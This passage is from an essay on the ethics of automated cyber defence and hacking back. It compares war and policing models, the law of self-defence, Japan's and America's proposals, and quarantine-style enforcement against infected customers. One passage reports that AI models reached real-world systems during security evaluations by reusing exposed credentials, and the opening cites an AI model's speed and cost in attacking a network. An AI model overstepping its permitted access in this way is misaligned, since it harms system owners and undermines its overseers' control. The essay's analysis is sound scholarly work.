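These times are much longer than a few seconds. A night shift could make many decisions in five hours, if somebody noticed the intruder. But even after a slow break-in, the damage can be quick, because a program already inside can delete files faster than anyone can read an alert. The attackers are also getting faster. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over a third of the time its predecessor took.

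The low price of these attacks may be a bigger problem than their speed. At $168 a run, attacking 1,000 networks like this one would cost $168,000. A security team that can handle one intruder in an afternoon can't handle forty, so it has to leave routine blocking to software even if a person could keep up with any single attack.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen something similar outside the laboratory. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that AI-assisted attacks have increased since September, and that AI makes attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. Yet the agency found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had similarly said that the danger comes from vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented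 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

If an attacker is using a flaw that the software's maker fixed two years ago, installing the update is a milder response than disabling the attacker's machine, and it also blocks later attackers who try the same flaw. A defender who has put off the update for two years would struggle to argue that hitting back was necessary.

But closing every hole is hard, and AI may help attackers more than defenders. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior official at the same agency, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. A company that doesn't yet trust AI to act freely on its own network has even less reason to trust it on a stranger's, so his warning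 is a weak argument for giving defenders stronger weapons.

### What twenty minutes are worth

The need to act quickly is a good reason to block attacks automatically. It is also a reason to counter-attack automatically if enough harm continues after the block.

Suppose an attack costs a company $1,000 a minute, and its staff need 20 minutes to work out where the attack is coming from. If nothing is done, the company loses $20,000 in that time. An automatic block that stops 95% of the damage reduces the loss to $1,000. An automatic counter-attack during those 20 minutes could therefore save at most another $1,000.

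Suppose the attack comes through 50 machines, 48 of which the attackers have hijacked from innocent people. Disabling a machine costs its owner $300, or $14,400 for all 48. The counter-attack looks proportionate compared with doing nothing, because it might save $20,000. But it is plainly unnecessary once the company has a working block, because it would do $14,400 of harm to save $1,000.

A company that had never built a way to block attacks could claim the whole $20,000 as the benefit of counter-attacking, but it would be responsible for its failure to prepare, like the bank without an identity check.

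The result can change when more is at stake. An attack on an ambulance dispatch system might do harm equivalent to $50,000 a minute. The 5% that gets past the block would then do $50,000 of harm over the 20 minutes, well above the innocent owners' loss of $14,400. On these figures, the need for speed supports an automatic counter-attack, provided that it works. But if the attackers can switch to 50 fresh machines within a minute, disabling the first 50 prevents only $2,500 of harm, far less than the owners lose.

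A firewall can't stop some attacks, such as a flood of traffic that fills the company's internet connection before it reaches the firewall. The company's internet provider can often filter out the flood earlier, on its own network. This is still blocking, and the network's owner has agreed to it, so the failure of one firewall doesn't mean the company's only remaining option is to break into somebody's machine.

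Mistakes are also easier to undo on the company's own network. If the software blocks a harmless customer, the company can let her back in after a minute. But the company may not know whom it has harmed if the software wipes an outside computer, such as one that runs a dental practice.

### Whose machine is it?

A firewall can block traffic regardless of who sent it, but a defender who strikes back needs to know who the attacker is, and attackers try to hide that. They route attacks through several countries and networks of hijacked computers, and they can make traffic appear to come from an uninvolved address.

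O'Meara (2025) explains in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that, under the law on when states may use force, a state may direct force only at whoever carried out the attack. If an attack seems to come from computers in some country, that doesn't show that its government, or even the computers' owners, were behind it. A state that can't identify its attacker isn't allowed to respond with force. O'Meara notes that this is a problem for any automated defence that goes beyond passive measures such as firewalls.

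Attribution has improved in recent years, and intelligence agencies can combine technical traces with other evidence. But that work takes time, which the defender doesn't have according to the argument from speed. Defenders who counter-attack faster will know less about whom they are hitting.

The attacker may not be hostile. According to Martin's September report, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. The owners of those systems had good reason to complain, but software that automatically struck back at the source might have hit a company they could have contacted or sued instead.

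Even a correctly traced attack may lead to a computer whose owner knows nothing about it. The two models treat such a computer differently. In war, a farmhouse becomes a lawful target if enemy soldiers are firing from it and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The loss of the house then no longer counts against the attack, though harm to anyone inside still does. By analogy, a dentist's computer would become a lawful target as soon as hackers used it.

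To the police, the same computer would be more like a stolen car. They may stop a thief who is driving it at a crowd, even if they have to damage the car to do so. But if they can get the thief out without wrecking it, they must, and afterwards they return it to its owner.

Most hijacked computers are more like the stolen car. The dentist, like the owner of the infected laptop, bears at most a little responsibility for the attack. Defenders can also often stop the attacker from using the computer by blocking its traffic or asking its internet provider to warn the owner, while soldiers facing a farmhouse usually have no similar option. The hackers may be enemies in every sense the war model requires, but that doesn't give the defender any claim against the dentist.

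### Could software judge self-defence?

O'Meara explains that a state at peace must have suffered an armed attack before it may use force at all. In the cyber context, this means an attack comparable in scale and effects to a grave attack with conventional weapons. The vast majority of cyber operations fall below even the lower threshold for a use of force. People who call network defence a war tend to think of the rules for soldiers who are already fighting, rather than this earlier test.

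Force must then be a last resort. If firewalls and similar measures reliably stop the whole attack, force is unnecessary. Repairing the weakness may also make it unnecessary. So the law on when a state may start using force is closer to the police officer's rule than to the soldier's, and a state can't avoid that law by declaring that it is at war with hackers.

The response must also be proportionate, which for O'Meara means that a state may use only the force needed to halt or repel the attack. The state need not respond in kind, so a cyber attack may in principle justify a conventional response. The state must also consider the overall harm to civilians and to other countries. A program that copies itself between machines can fail both tests, because nobody can aim it reliably or predict how much damage it will do. O'Meara advises states to limit their first response until they know the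 full extent of the threat.

Haataja asks what software would have to do to apply such rules. He imagines a program called Chaos that protects the government networks of state A. When blocking fails to stop an attack from state B, Chaos traces the source and disables the computers there. To use force lawfully in self-defence, Chaos would have to establish that B was responsible, in fact and in law. It would have to determine whether the deaths, injuries and destruction amounted to an armed attack. It would also have to rule out blocking and diplomacy, and choose a proportionate response.

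Programmers could write some of this into the software as technical thresholds. Haataja thinks other parts depend on politics and strategy, which are hard to code. Suppose Chaos finds a hidden program that would let B open the floodgates of A's dams. Whether B means to use it depends partly on current relations between the two governments. It would also be hard to show that force was necessary, since Chaos could delete the program instead.

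Haataja concludes that retaliation is harder to keep lawful than a planned attack. His example of a planned attack is Stuxnet, a program reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, which damaged about 1,000 machines at an Iranian uranium plant. Its makers knew the plant's equipment in detail and designed the program to damage only that configuration. It accidentally spread to other countries but did no damage there. Whether or not the attack was lawful, its planners could consider its effects beforehand, whereas a program that retaliates has to assess an attack its makers have never seen.

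A state can't excuse a mistake by saying that the software acted unexpectedly, because a state can violate another's sovereignty or use force unlawfully without intending to. Haataja accepts that automatic self-defence might be lawful if a program could make all these judgements correctly. He recommends thorough testing, and limits such as having the program erase itself after a set time.

Margulies is more willing to let states use autonomous software. He worries that a strict reading of proportionality favours whoever attacks first. He would therefore allow the victim a "margin of appreciation", or some leeway in judging how strongly to respond. This would cover both self-defence and countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts short of force that a state may take to make another state meet its obligations.

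The victim would get this leeway only if it took precautions. It should study its adversary's networks in advance and use more than one system, so that one can monitor another. It should help to repair the damage it causes, including damage in third countries, and regularly review how the software has performed. Margulies wants these precautions because autonomous software can give arbitrary answers when small details change, and because people tend to trust it too much. He accepts that the law behind part of this duty of care is still developing outside armed conflict.

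Repair and review would make automatic counter-attacks less bad, and both fit the policing model. Advance study is a more awkward requirement, because a state that wants to be ready to respond within seconds has to enter other countries' networks before anyone has attacked it. States tolerate a good deal of spying on one another, but a company that did the same would probably be committing a crime. A map of the adversary's own network also would not show a bystander's computer, such as a dentist's, that the attackers had hijacked that morning.

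### May a company hit back?

Companies run most of the networks that need defending, and many have better engineers than their governments. In the paper on private cyber operations discussed earlier, Pattison argues that firms may defend networks but should not attack others. On the account of active defence used here, a firm may block and divert attacks and set decoys, but not enter the machine an attack comes from.

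It can be unclear whether an act is a defence or an attack. Deleting a spying program from the dentist's computer defends the company and helps the dentist, but it requires breaking into her computer. Haataja's point about effects is useful here. A rule that depended on the company's motive would hardly restrain anyone, because everybody who hits back calls it defence, but a court can check compliance with a rule that depends on who owns the computer.

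Mistakes are a strong reason for the limit. If a company in Ohio mistakenly disables a server in a foreign ministry, that government may well suspect the United States, and the dispute could harm millions of people who had no say in it. The company answers to its owners and customers, who want their files safe and may care little about people abroad. A government can act badly too, but its citizens can at least hold it to account.

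Supporters of hacking back can answer that the police may never act. A company that loses its designs to foreign hackers can report the theft and hear nothing for a year. When no authority will help, we accept that a farmer may run after a thief who is leading away his cow and take it back. On this view, forbidding the company to do the same leaves it with a right to its property that nobody will enforce.

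This is a serious argument, but stolen data is not much like a stolen cow, because a farmer who recovers his cow takes it away from the thief. A company that deletes its designs from a server in another country gains something only if the thief has kept no other copy, which it can seldom know. The pursuit may also pass through computers belonging to people who have done nothing wrong.

The argument is stronger when the machine clearly belongs to the attacker, the attack is still going on, and no authority will act. The attacker himself then seems to have no grounds for complaint. But acting could still harm relations between states, and a company would need good evidence on all three points. The supposed reason for letting software decide is that the response must come within seconds, and the company couldn't get that evidence so quickly.

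Companies and governments can also divide the work. Sekoia, for example, found a way to remove the PlugX malware, and the authorities decided whether to use it.

### Warrants, a commission and letters of marque

Three institutions, one of them only proposed, would put active defence under some kind of authority:

| | FBI warrants against PlugX | Japan's active cyber defence law | US marque bill |
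|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The FBI | Police, or the Self-Defense Forces on the prime minister's orders | Private people and companies with a licence |
| Who approves it? | A federal court | An independent commission, with an exception for emergencies | The president |
| Against what? | Infected computers in the United States | Servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad | People and property abroad |
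| Status | Operation finished in January 2025 | Passed in May 2025, to take full effect by 2027 | Introduced in August 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

The US Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI had removed the PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers. Working with French police and the security company Sekoia, the FBI sent the malware its own self-delete command. The FBI tested the command beforehand and reported that the command did not affect the computers' normal functions or collect anything from them. It obtained nine warrants from a court in Pennsylvania and notified the owners through their internet providers.

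This operation follows the policing model closely, even though the hackers worked for a foreign state. The FBI removed the malware and left the infected computers intact. In the example of the 48 hijacked machines, a clean-up that cost each owner $1 would do $48 of harm instead of $14,400, so even a small benefit would justify it. However, few attackers include a delete command in their malware.

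The warrants were an imperfect safeguard, because the judges heard only from the government and the owners could hardly object to a search they didn't know about. One faulty command might have damaged thousands of computers at once, which makes the testing at least as important as the warrant. The process was also slow. Sekoia bought the address in September 2023, and the FBI got its first warrant eleven months later, in August 2024. That delay may be tolerable for an old infection, but a process that slow would be useless against an ongoing attack on a power station.

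Japan's law is meant for attacks of that kind. It lets specially appointed police officers enter and disable a server to prevent serious harm. The prime minister can send in the Self-Defense Forces against especially sophisticated and organised attacks from abroad. The commission normally has to approve the operation first, but in an emergency it is told afterwards.

The commission is a real check if officers use that exception rarely, say for one attack in fifty. If they treat every attack as an emergency, the commission will only review operations after the damage is done. That would still be worth having, particularly if it published its findings.

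The commission's authority covers Japanese officers but not the owner of a server in Marseille. The officers must consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad, which should reduce the risk of a diplomatic dispute. But the French government regards unauthorised entry into French systems as a violation of its sovereignty, so Japan would need French consent or some justification in international law. If the other government is willing to help, telephoning it might be milder and more effective than acting directly against the server. The Japanese power is most useful when the other government won't answer, but a mistake could also be most dangerous in those cases.

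The American bill departs furthest from policing. David Schweikert, a Republican in the House of Representatives, introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act to revive letters of marque for use against online fraud. These licences allowed private ships to seize enemy vessels, and the US Constitution still lets Congress grant them. The bill would let the president license private people and companies to act outside the United States and seize anyone he determines to be a member of a cybercrime enterprise responsible for an act of aggression against the country, along with that person's property.

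This is status-based targeting, and the president decides who has the status. It would be a poor fit for scam compounds, because many of the people working in them are prisoners. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. These people belong to the enterprise in much the same way as McMahan's Iraqi conscripts belonged to their army. If a licence required only membership, a private company could seize them along with the gang that locked them in.

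Under the old system, a privateer who captured a ship normally had to bring it before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful and could order him to return the ship to its owner. The bill requires licence holders to post a bond but sets up no such court, so a hosting company in Singapore whose servers they wrongly seized would first have to find a court willing to hear its case.

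## Mixed models and alternatives to both

The American bill defines its targets by membership in a group, as armies do, but the targets are scammers, whom police would normally arrest. Mixtures like this are common, so an operator may not have to choose between the two models. It could combine them or model its system on others who enforce rules, such as security guards, referees and public health officers.

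In another invented case, a retired teacher uses her computer to write to her grandchildren, but it has caught a virus and sends out 20,000 spam emails a day without her knowledge. She has been no more careless than most people. Her internet provider's software detects the traffic. The provider can refuse her outgoing email, cut off her connection until the computer is clean, or cancel her account. She is neither the suspect that police would look for nor the enemy that soldiers would, but the spam still has to stop because some of it carries the virus to other people.

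### Force short of war

In the preface to the fourth edition of *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer proposed separate standards, which he called jus ad vim, for the use of force outside war. The name is modeled on jus ad bellum, the principles on when to go to war. His main example was the containment of Iraq by an arms embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones from 1991 to 2003. Under international law, embargoes and the enforcement of no-fly zones are acts of war. Walzer thought it was common sense that they differ from a full-scale attack and are much easier to justify. He would allow preventive force, though not normally preventive war, against a brutal regime that has attacked or murdered people before and seems likely to do it again.

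The philosopher Tony Coady objects that a separate standard for small attacks will make them easier to start, and that small attacks tend to grow. He compares this to the use of drones for targeted killing, which began with claims of great accuracy but went on to hit people unconnected to the conflict. He also dislikes the word "force" because it makes rocket strikes and bombing raids sound milder than "violence" would. He fears that a country with overwhelming military power will come to see its smaller attacks as a kind of policing.

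Coady's first objection is about states, but it also applies to software. Suppose a ban costs an innocent customer $400, and a company that uses bans sparingly wrongly bans 100 customers a year, doing $40,000 of harm. It then switches to one-day suspensions, which cost an innocent customer $40 each. Because suspensions seem mild, the company lowers its threshold and suspends 2,000 innocent customers a year. The total harm doubles to $80,000, even though each suspension does a tenth as much harm as a ban.

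Ford, in *Jus ad Vim and the Just Use of Lethal Force-Short-of-War*, defends a much stricter version of Walzer's idea of jus ad vim. He starts from cases such as the killing of Osama bin Laden, who was out of reach of the police but whose group, being neither a state nor a political community, could not in Ford's view fight a war. Ford thinks soldiers in such cases should follow much tighter rules than in war, though perhaps not quite as tight as those for police in an orderly society. He points out that Walzer protects bystanders only by the ordinary rule of war, and that if jus ad vim allows the same civilian deaths as war, it is hard to see what it adds.

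Ford replies to Coady that looser standards lead to more violence only if nobody adds new limits along with them, and he suggests four such limits. The table turns each one into a requirement on an enforcement system, which Ford does not do.

| Ford's limit on soldiers | Requirement on an enforcement system | The teacher's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable bystander deaths are forbidden, or no higher than an ordinary police operation would accept | Keep harm to people who share an address, device or account as low as possible | Stop the spam without cutting off her husband's phone calls |
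| Better evidence that the target is a culpable threat | Before any severe act, find evidence about the person as well as the machine | Find out whether she is a spammer or has a virus |
| Each operation must pass its own test of last resort | Compare each act with milder ones, instead of relying on the importance of the whole campaign | Refuse her outgoing email before cutting off the connection |
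| Soldiers answer personally for using force, and may decide not to shoot | Name someone who answers for the threshold, and let staff overrule the software | Let the support desk reconnect her |

The evidence requirement matters most to the teacher. Ford defines justified lethal force short of war as killing someone who is a "culpable unjust threat". The author of the virus may be culpable, but the teacher is not, so jus ad vim gives the provider no extra permission to act against her. To refuse her outgoing email, the provider needs a reason that holds even for innocent people. One such reason is that she loses little, since she can still send messages from her phone.

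Jus ad vim is more useful against an organised ring. Ford would consider force against a group that has little or no regard for other people's rights, has a record of unjust killing or maiming, and gives good reason to expect more. He also thinks the framework helps with people who can't do harm now but probably will when they get the chance. This describes the dormant accounts of a known scam ring quite well if we replace killing with fraud, so a platform that kept to the four limits could act before those accounts sent their first message.

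Personal responsibility is the hardest of the four to carry over to AI systems. A soldier can look at a man and decide not to fire, but nobody looks at each of the 100,000 payments that a system blocks. An engineer can answer for the threshold that blocks them, but responsibility for 100,000 acts at once is rather abstract. A company could make it less abstract by having the people who set the threshold spend a day each month hearing appeals.

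Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun developed Walzer's idea into a distinct set of principles. Frowe (2016), in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim*, argues that this set is redundant and seems necessary only because its defenders read the principles for going to war in an implausible way. In a further exchange (Brunstetter and Frowe 2016), Brunstetter answered that there is a grey area between law enforcement and war in which the moral rules are unclear. His example is the American drone campaigns, which the government defends in the language of just war.

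Frowe's view fits well with Gastineau's. If necessity and proportionality already adjust to the size of the threat, a raid by ten soldiers does not need its own principles. But a provider has to decide in advance what its software will do at each score, so it needs more specific rules than "it depends on the circumstances." Ford's limits are useful as a checklist even if they follow from principles we already had.

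### Permissions without protections

Ford adds police protections to a soldier's powers. A government can also combine the powers of police and soldiers without the protections. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, David Luban, the philosopher who described the two cultures of military law, accused the United States of doing this in its "war on terror".

The government claimed the permissions of war. Luban (2015) explains in *Human Rights Thinking and the Laws of War* that these include acting on weaker evidence than peacetime law would accept. But the laws of war also protect enemy soldiers. They may fight back, and a captor may hold them only until the war ends and may not punish them merely for fighting. The government denied suspected terrorists these protections, arguing that they were criminals. It also denied them the protections of criminal suspects, such as a lawyer and a trial,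 arguing that they were enemies. Innocent suspects were worst off because they had no hearing at which to show they were innocent.

José Padilla, an American citizen, is Luban's clearest example. Civilian officers arrested him in Chicago in 2002. The government then declared him an enemy combatant, held him as a military prisoner, and did not charge him with a crime until 2005. The evidence for his status was a statement by an official in Washington. The judge said courts were perfectly able to assess such evidence but concluded that he had to defer to the president. Luban thinks the government chose the label mainly to question Padilla without a lawyer and to expand the president's powers.

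Luban thinks it is dogmatic to deny that a conflict with terrorists can ever be a war, since in some places nobody can arrest them. He therefore does not conclude that police standards should apply everywhere. He adds that the law of self-defence can be so strict in peacetime because people can usually run away or call the police. That reason also applies to the provider, which has the teacher's name and address and can phone her.

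He favours some mixing himself, since he wants concern for human rights to shape how soldiers treat civilians. He thinks, for instance, that soldiers must accept at least as much risk to spare the enemy's civilians as to spare their own. Whether a mix is acceptable therefore depends on which parts an operator borrows. A provider that acts as fast as the war model allows should also accept the policing model's duty to hear the customer afterwards.

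Brooks (2004), in *War Everywhere*, is more sceptical about keeping the two models apart. She argues that globalisation and terrorism have blurred the distinctions between war and crime, soldier and civilian, and home and abroad, and that human rights groups who insist on the old distinctions are defending a position they are likely to lose. This alarms her, because governments can exploit the blurring. But some protections do not depend on these distinctions. Torture is forbidden, and the minimum standards of humane treatment are essentially the same, whether a prisoner is a soldier, a criminal or a civilian.

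An operator could use the same device, although Brooks does not discuss operators, by listing a few protections that every customer keeps however the software classifies her. A notice and a way to reach a human being would be sensible choices. The teacher would then learn that her computer was infected even if the provider had classified her as a spammer. The provider would have to delay the notice in a few cases, such as a police investigation, but it would not have to decide which model it was following before telling her anything.

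### Citizens and enemies

In *Bürgerstrafrecht und Feindstrafrecht* (2004), the German legal scholar Jakobs describes a similar mixture within ordinary criminal law, distinguishing criminal law for citizens from criminal law for enemies. When a court punishes a citizen, it contradicts what he did and affirms that the rule still holds. This takes him seriously as a person who could have acted otherwise. Enemy criminal law treats the offender as a source of danger and tries to remove that danger, without communicating anything to him.

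Jakobs means these as two poles and thinks almost every real law contains something of both. Under German law, a man who plans a killing alone commits a crime only when he starts to carry it out. The ringleader of a terrorist group commits one as soon as he founds it, perhaps years before any attack, and faces 3 to 15 years in prison. Jakobs calls such a sentence preventive detention under the name of punishment.

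Jakobs does not intend "enemy" simply as a criticism. In his view, we can treat people as persons only if we can broadly rely on them to keep the law, and someone who rejects the legal order in principle gives no such assurance. He argues that a state that treated such a person as a citizen anyway would violate everyone else's right to security. But he accepts that the state need not take away all of an enemy's rights, and that it may hold back to keep a later peace possible.

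He also thinks that a clearly separate law for enemies would do less damage than scattering pieces of it through the ordinary law. After a Belgian offered to kill the German chancellor, Bismarck, for money in the 1870s, Germany made it a crime to prepare serious offences, with fairly mild penalties. In 1943 it tied the penalty to that of the planned crime, and it has never reversed the change. As a result, a rule that might suit terrorists also covers people who plan a simple robbery.

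Ambos (2006), in *Feindstrafrecht*, reports that Jakobs's theory caused a stir well beyond Germany, especially in Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries, and criticises Jakobs for ambiguity. Krasmann (2007), in *Enemy on the Border*, attacks the theory as a programme for a preventive state. The Taiwanese legal scholar 陳 (2009) finds no basis for it in the Enlightenment philosophers Jakobs relies on. He argues that the laws Jakobs cites are really emergency laws, which can be legitimate without anyone calling the offender an enemy if they meet strict conditions and include safeguards.

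This last criticism seems right, and there is also a problem with evidence. To know that a man rejects the law in principle, a court would have to examine what he has done and why, with someone to speak for him. If the state withdraws his protections before that examination, it withdraws them from someone who is still only a suspect. Jakobs himself writes that a rule cutting off terrorist prisoners from their lawyers applies to the "presumed" terrorist.

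His distinction does suit machines. The teacher's computer is only a source of danger, so the provider can stop its traffic and owes it no explanation. It would be a mistake to treat the teacher the same way, because she would happily have the computer cleaned if somebody told her about the virus.

A careless system can combine the faults that Luban and Jakobs describe. Suppose the provider cancels every home account that sends more than 500 emails in an hour. The rule catches 1,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to spammers and 950 to people with infected computers. The provider has so far acted like an army, by category and without warning. It then records each customer in an industry register as "terminated for abuse", keeps her deposit and refuses to take her back. These are penalties, which would be fair only if someone had first established that she was responsible.

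The teacher now has the protections of neither model. A suspect would have had a hearing before the penalty, and an enemy soldier would go home when the fighting stopped, with no finding of guilt against him. The register makes things worse if other companies rely on it. If five refuse her because of the entry, a sixth may mistake those refusals for five separate findings, though they all come from one infected computer.

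The provider could correct this in two ways. If it acts on the category alone, it should only stop the spam, restore the service once the computer is clean and record nothing against her. To punish spammers, it has to separate the 50 from the 950 first. A platform faces the same choice when it deletes accounts for being linked to a scam ring and then treats the deletion as proof of fraud when their owners open new ones.

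### Guards and referees

Private security guards show what an operator may do without being a police officer or a soldier. A guard can turn a man away from a nightclub without proving that the man has ever hit anyone, because the guard acts for the owner, who may keep people out for many reasons. Similarly, a company that runs an email service can refuse the teacher's messages without deciding whether she is a spammer. The guard's powers end roughly at the edge of the property. He may not follow the man home and search his flat, just as the email company may not break into the teacher's computer to delete the virus.

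The comparison fits the teacher's own provider less well. She pays for her connection and depends on it, so cutting her off is more like a landlord changing the locks than a guard turning away a stranger. The comparison also depends on her being able to go elsewhere. If every nightclub in town hired the same guard, his opinion of someone would decide whether that person could go out at all, and a shared blocklist can give one company's opinion the same reach. A guard also works for whoever pays him, so he has little reason to care about people outside the club, but most of the teacher's spam goes to people who are not her provider's customers.

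A referee works for the game as a whole. This makes refereeing a useful model for the many rules that do not protect anyone from danger, such as a forum's rule that posts about clocks must include the maker's name. A footballer who is offside has done nothing immoral, and the referee can penalize him without showing that he threatened anybody. The players accepted the rules when they joined, and the rules make the game better. The referee also has to decide quickly, and everyone accepts that he will sometimes be wrong.

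Referees also offer a good standard for penalties. A referee punishes a minor foul with a free kick, and the player carries on. A sporting body that wants to ban a player for life would normally hold a hearing, because the ban affects how the player earns a living. A forum that removes a misplaced post acts like the referee. Closing the account for good is closer to a life ban, so the forum should offer a similar hearing.

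The teacher's case fits this model badly. Her provider's terms probably forbid mass emailing, and a strict referee might say that her computer broke them, whatever she intended. But she didn't send the emails, and even a strict referee would hesitate to penalise a player who was pushed into an opponent. The people who receive the spam are not party to her agreement with the provider, so it can't settle what the provider owes them. The model fits banks even less well, because somebody who needs an account to receive her wages has not freely chosen to accept the bank's rules.

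A referee must also be neutral, but a platform that penalises posts criticising its own products has a stake in the outcome.

### Quarantine

A public health officer may order a passenger to stay in a cabin because someone on the ship has a dangerous disease. The passenger has done nothing wrong, the officer doesn't accuse her of anything, and she may not even be ill. The order ends when she tests negative or enough time has passed to show that she isn't infectious. Since she gives up her freedom to protect other people, they seem to owe her something, such as meals, medical care and her lost wages.

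This model fits the teacher's case best because it explains how the provider can restrict her even though she is innocent, which is hard to explain under the policing and war models. Under this model, the provider should restrict only what spreads the infection. If refusing her outgoing email is enough, it should leave the rest of her connection alone. It should tell her about the virus without recording an offence, help her remove it, and lift the restriction as soon as the computer is clean.

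Compensation need not be expensive. Suppose a provider with a million customers quarantines 10,000 of them a year, for two days each, and pays them $15 a day. The total is $300,000 a year, or 30 cents per customer. If a slow help desk stretches each quarantine to ten days, the total rises to $1.5 million, which gives the provider a reason to hire more staff. The reason for compensating these customers is the same as the reason the hiker owes money for the furniture he burned in the blizzard.

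Full compensation for everyone would be too generous. A customer who has ignored three warnings to update his computer is partly responsible for the infection, and a spammer who installed the program himself should get nothing. The provider therefore has to decide who is at fault eventually, but quarantine lets it stop the spam first and make that decision after it has examined the evidence and the customer has had a chance to reply.

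There is a danger in a model that needs no suspicion of the person. If an operator may restrict innocent people whenever it would protect others, it could quarantine the whole hall of residence because of one laptop, or every customer from a town where fraud is common. Quarantine officers sometimes confine a whole ship, but they need strong evidence of a serious disease, and they should let people off as soon as they can test them. An operator would have to meet similar conditions, so the shop should block the hall of residence only until it can tell the infected laptop from the others.

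The model also depends on a test for recovery. A technician can usually tell whether a computer still has the virus, and the provider can see whether the spam has stopped. No comparable test shows that a suspected fraudster has become honest, so a "quarantine" of his account could go on for years. A bank can still hold a single payment while it checks who made it, because it can find that out within a day.

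The disease model fits posts less well. A rumour about a vaccine may spread like a disease, and a platform may have to slow it down before anyone has had time to check it. But the person who posted it has reasons for believing it, and occasionally she will be right. A technician dealing with a virus has no such reasons to consider, but a moderator who treats her belief as an infection may never find out that the platform had the facts wrong.
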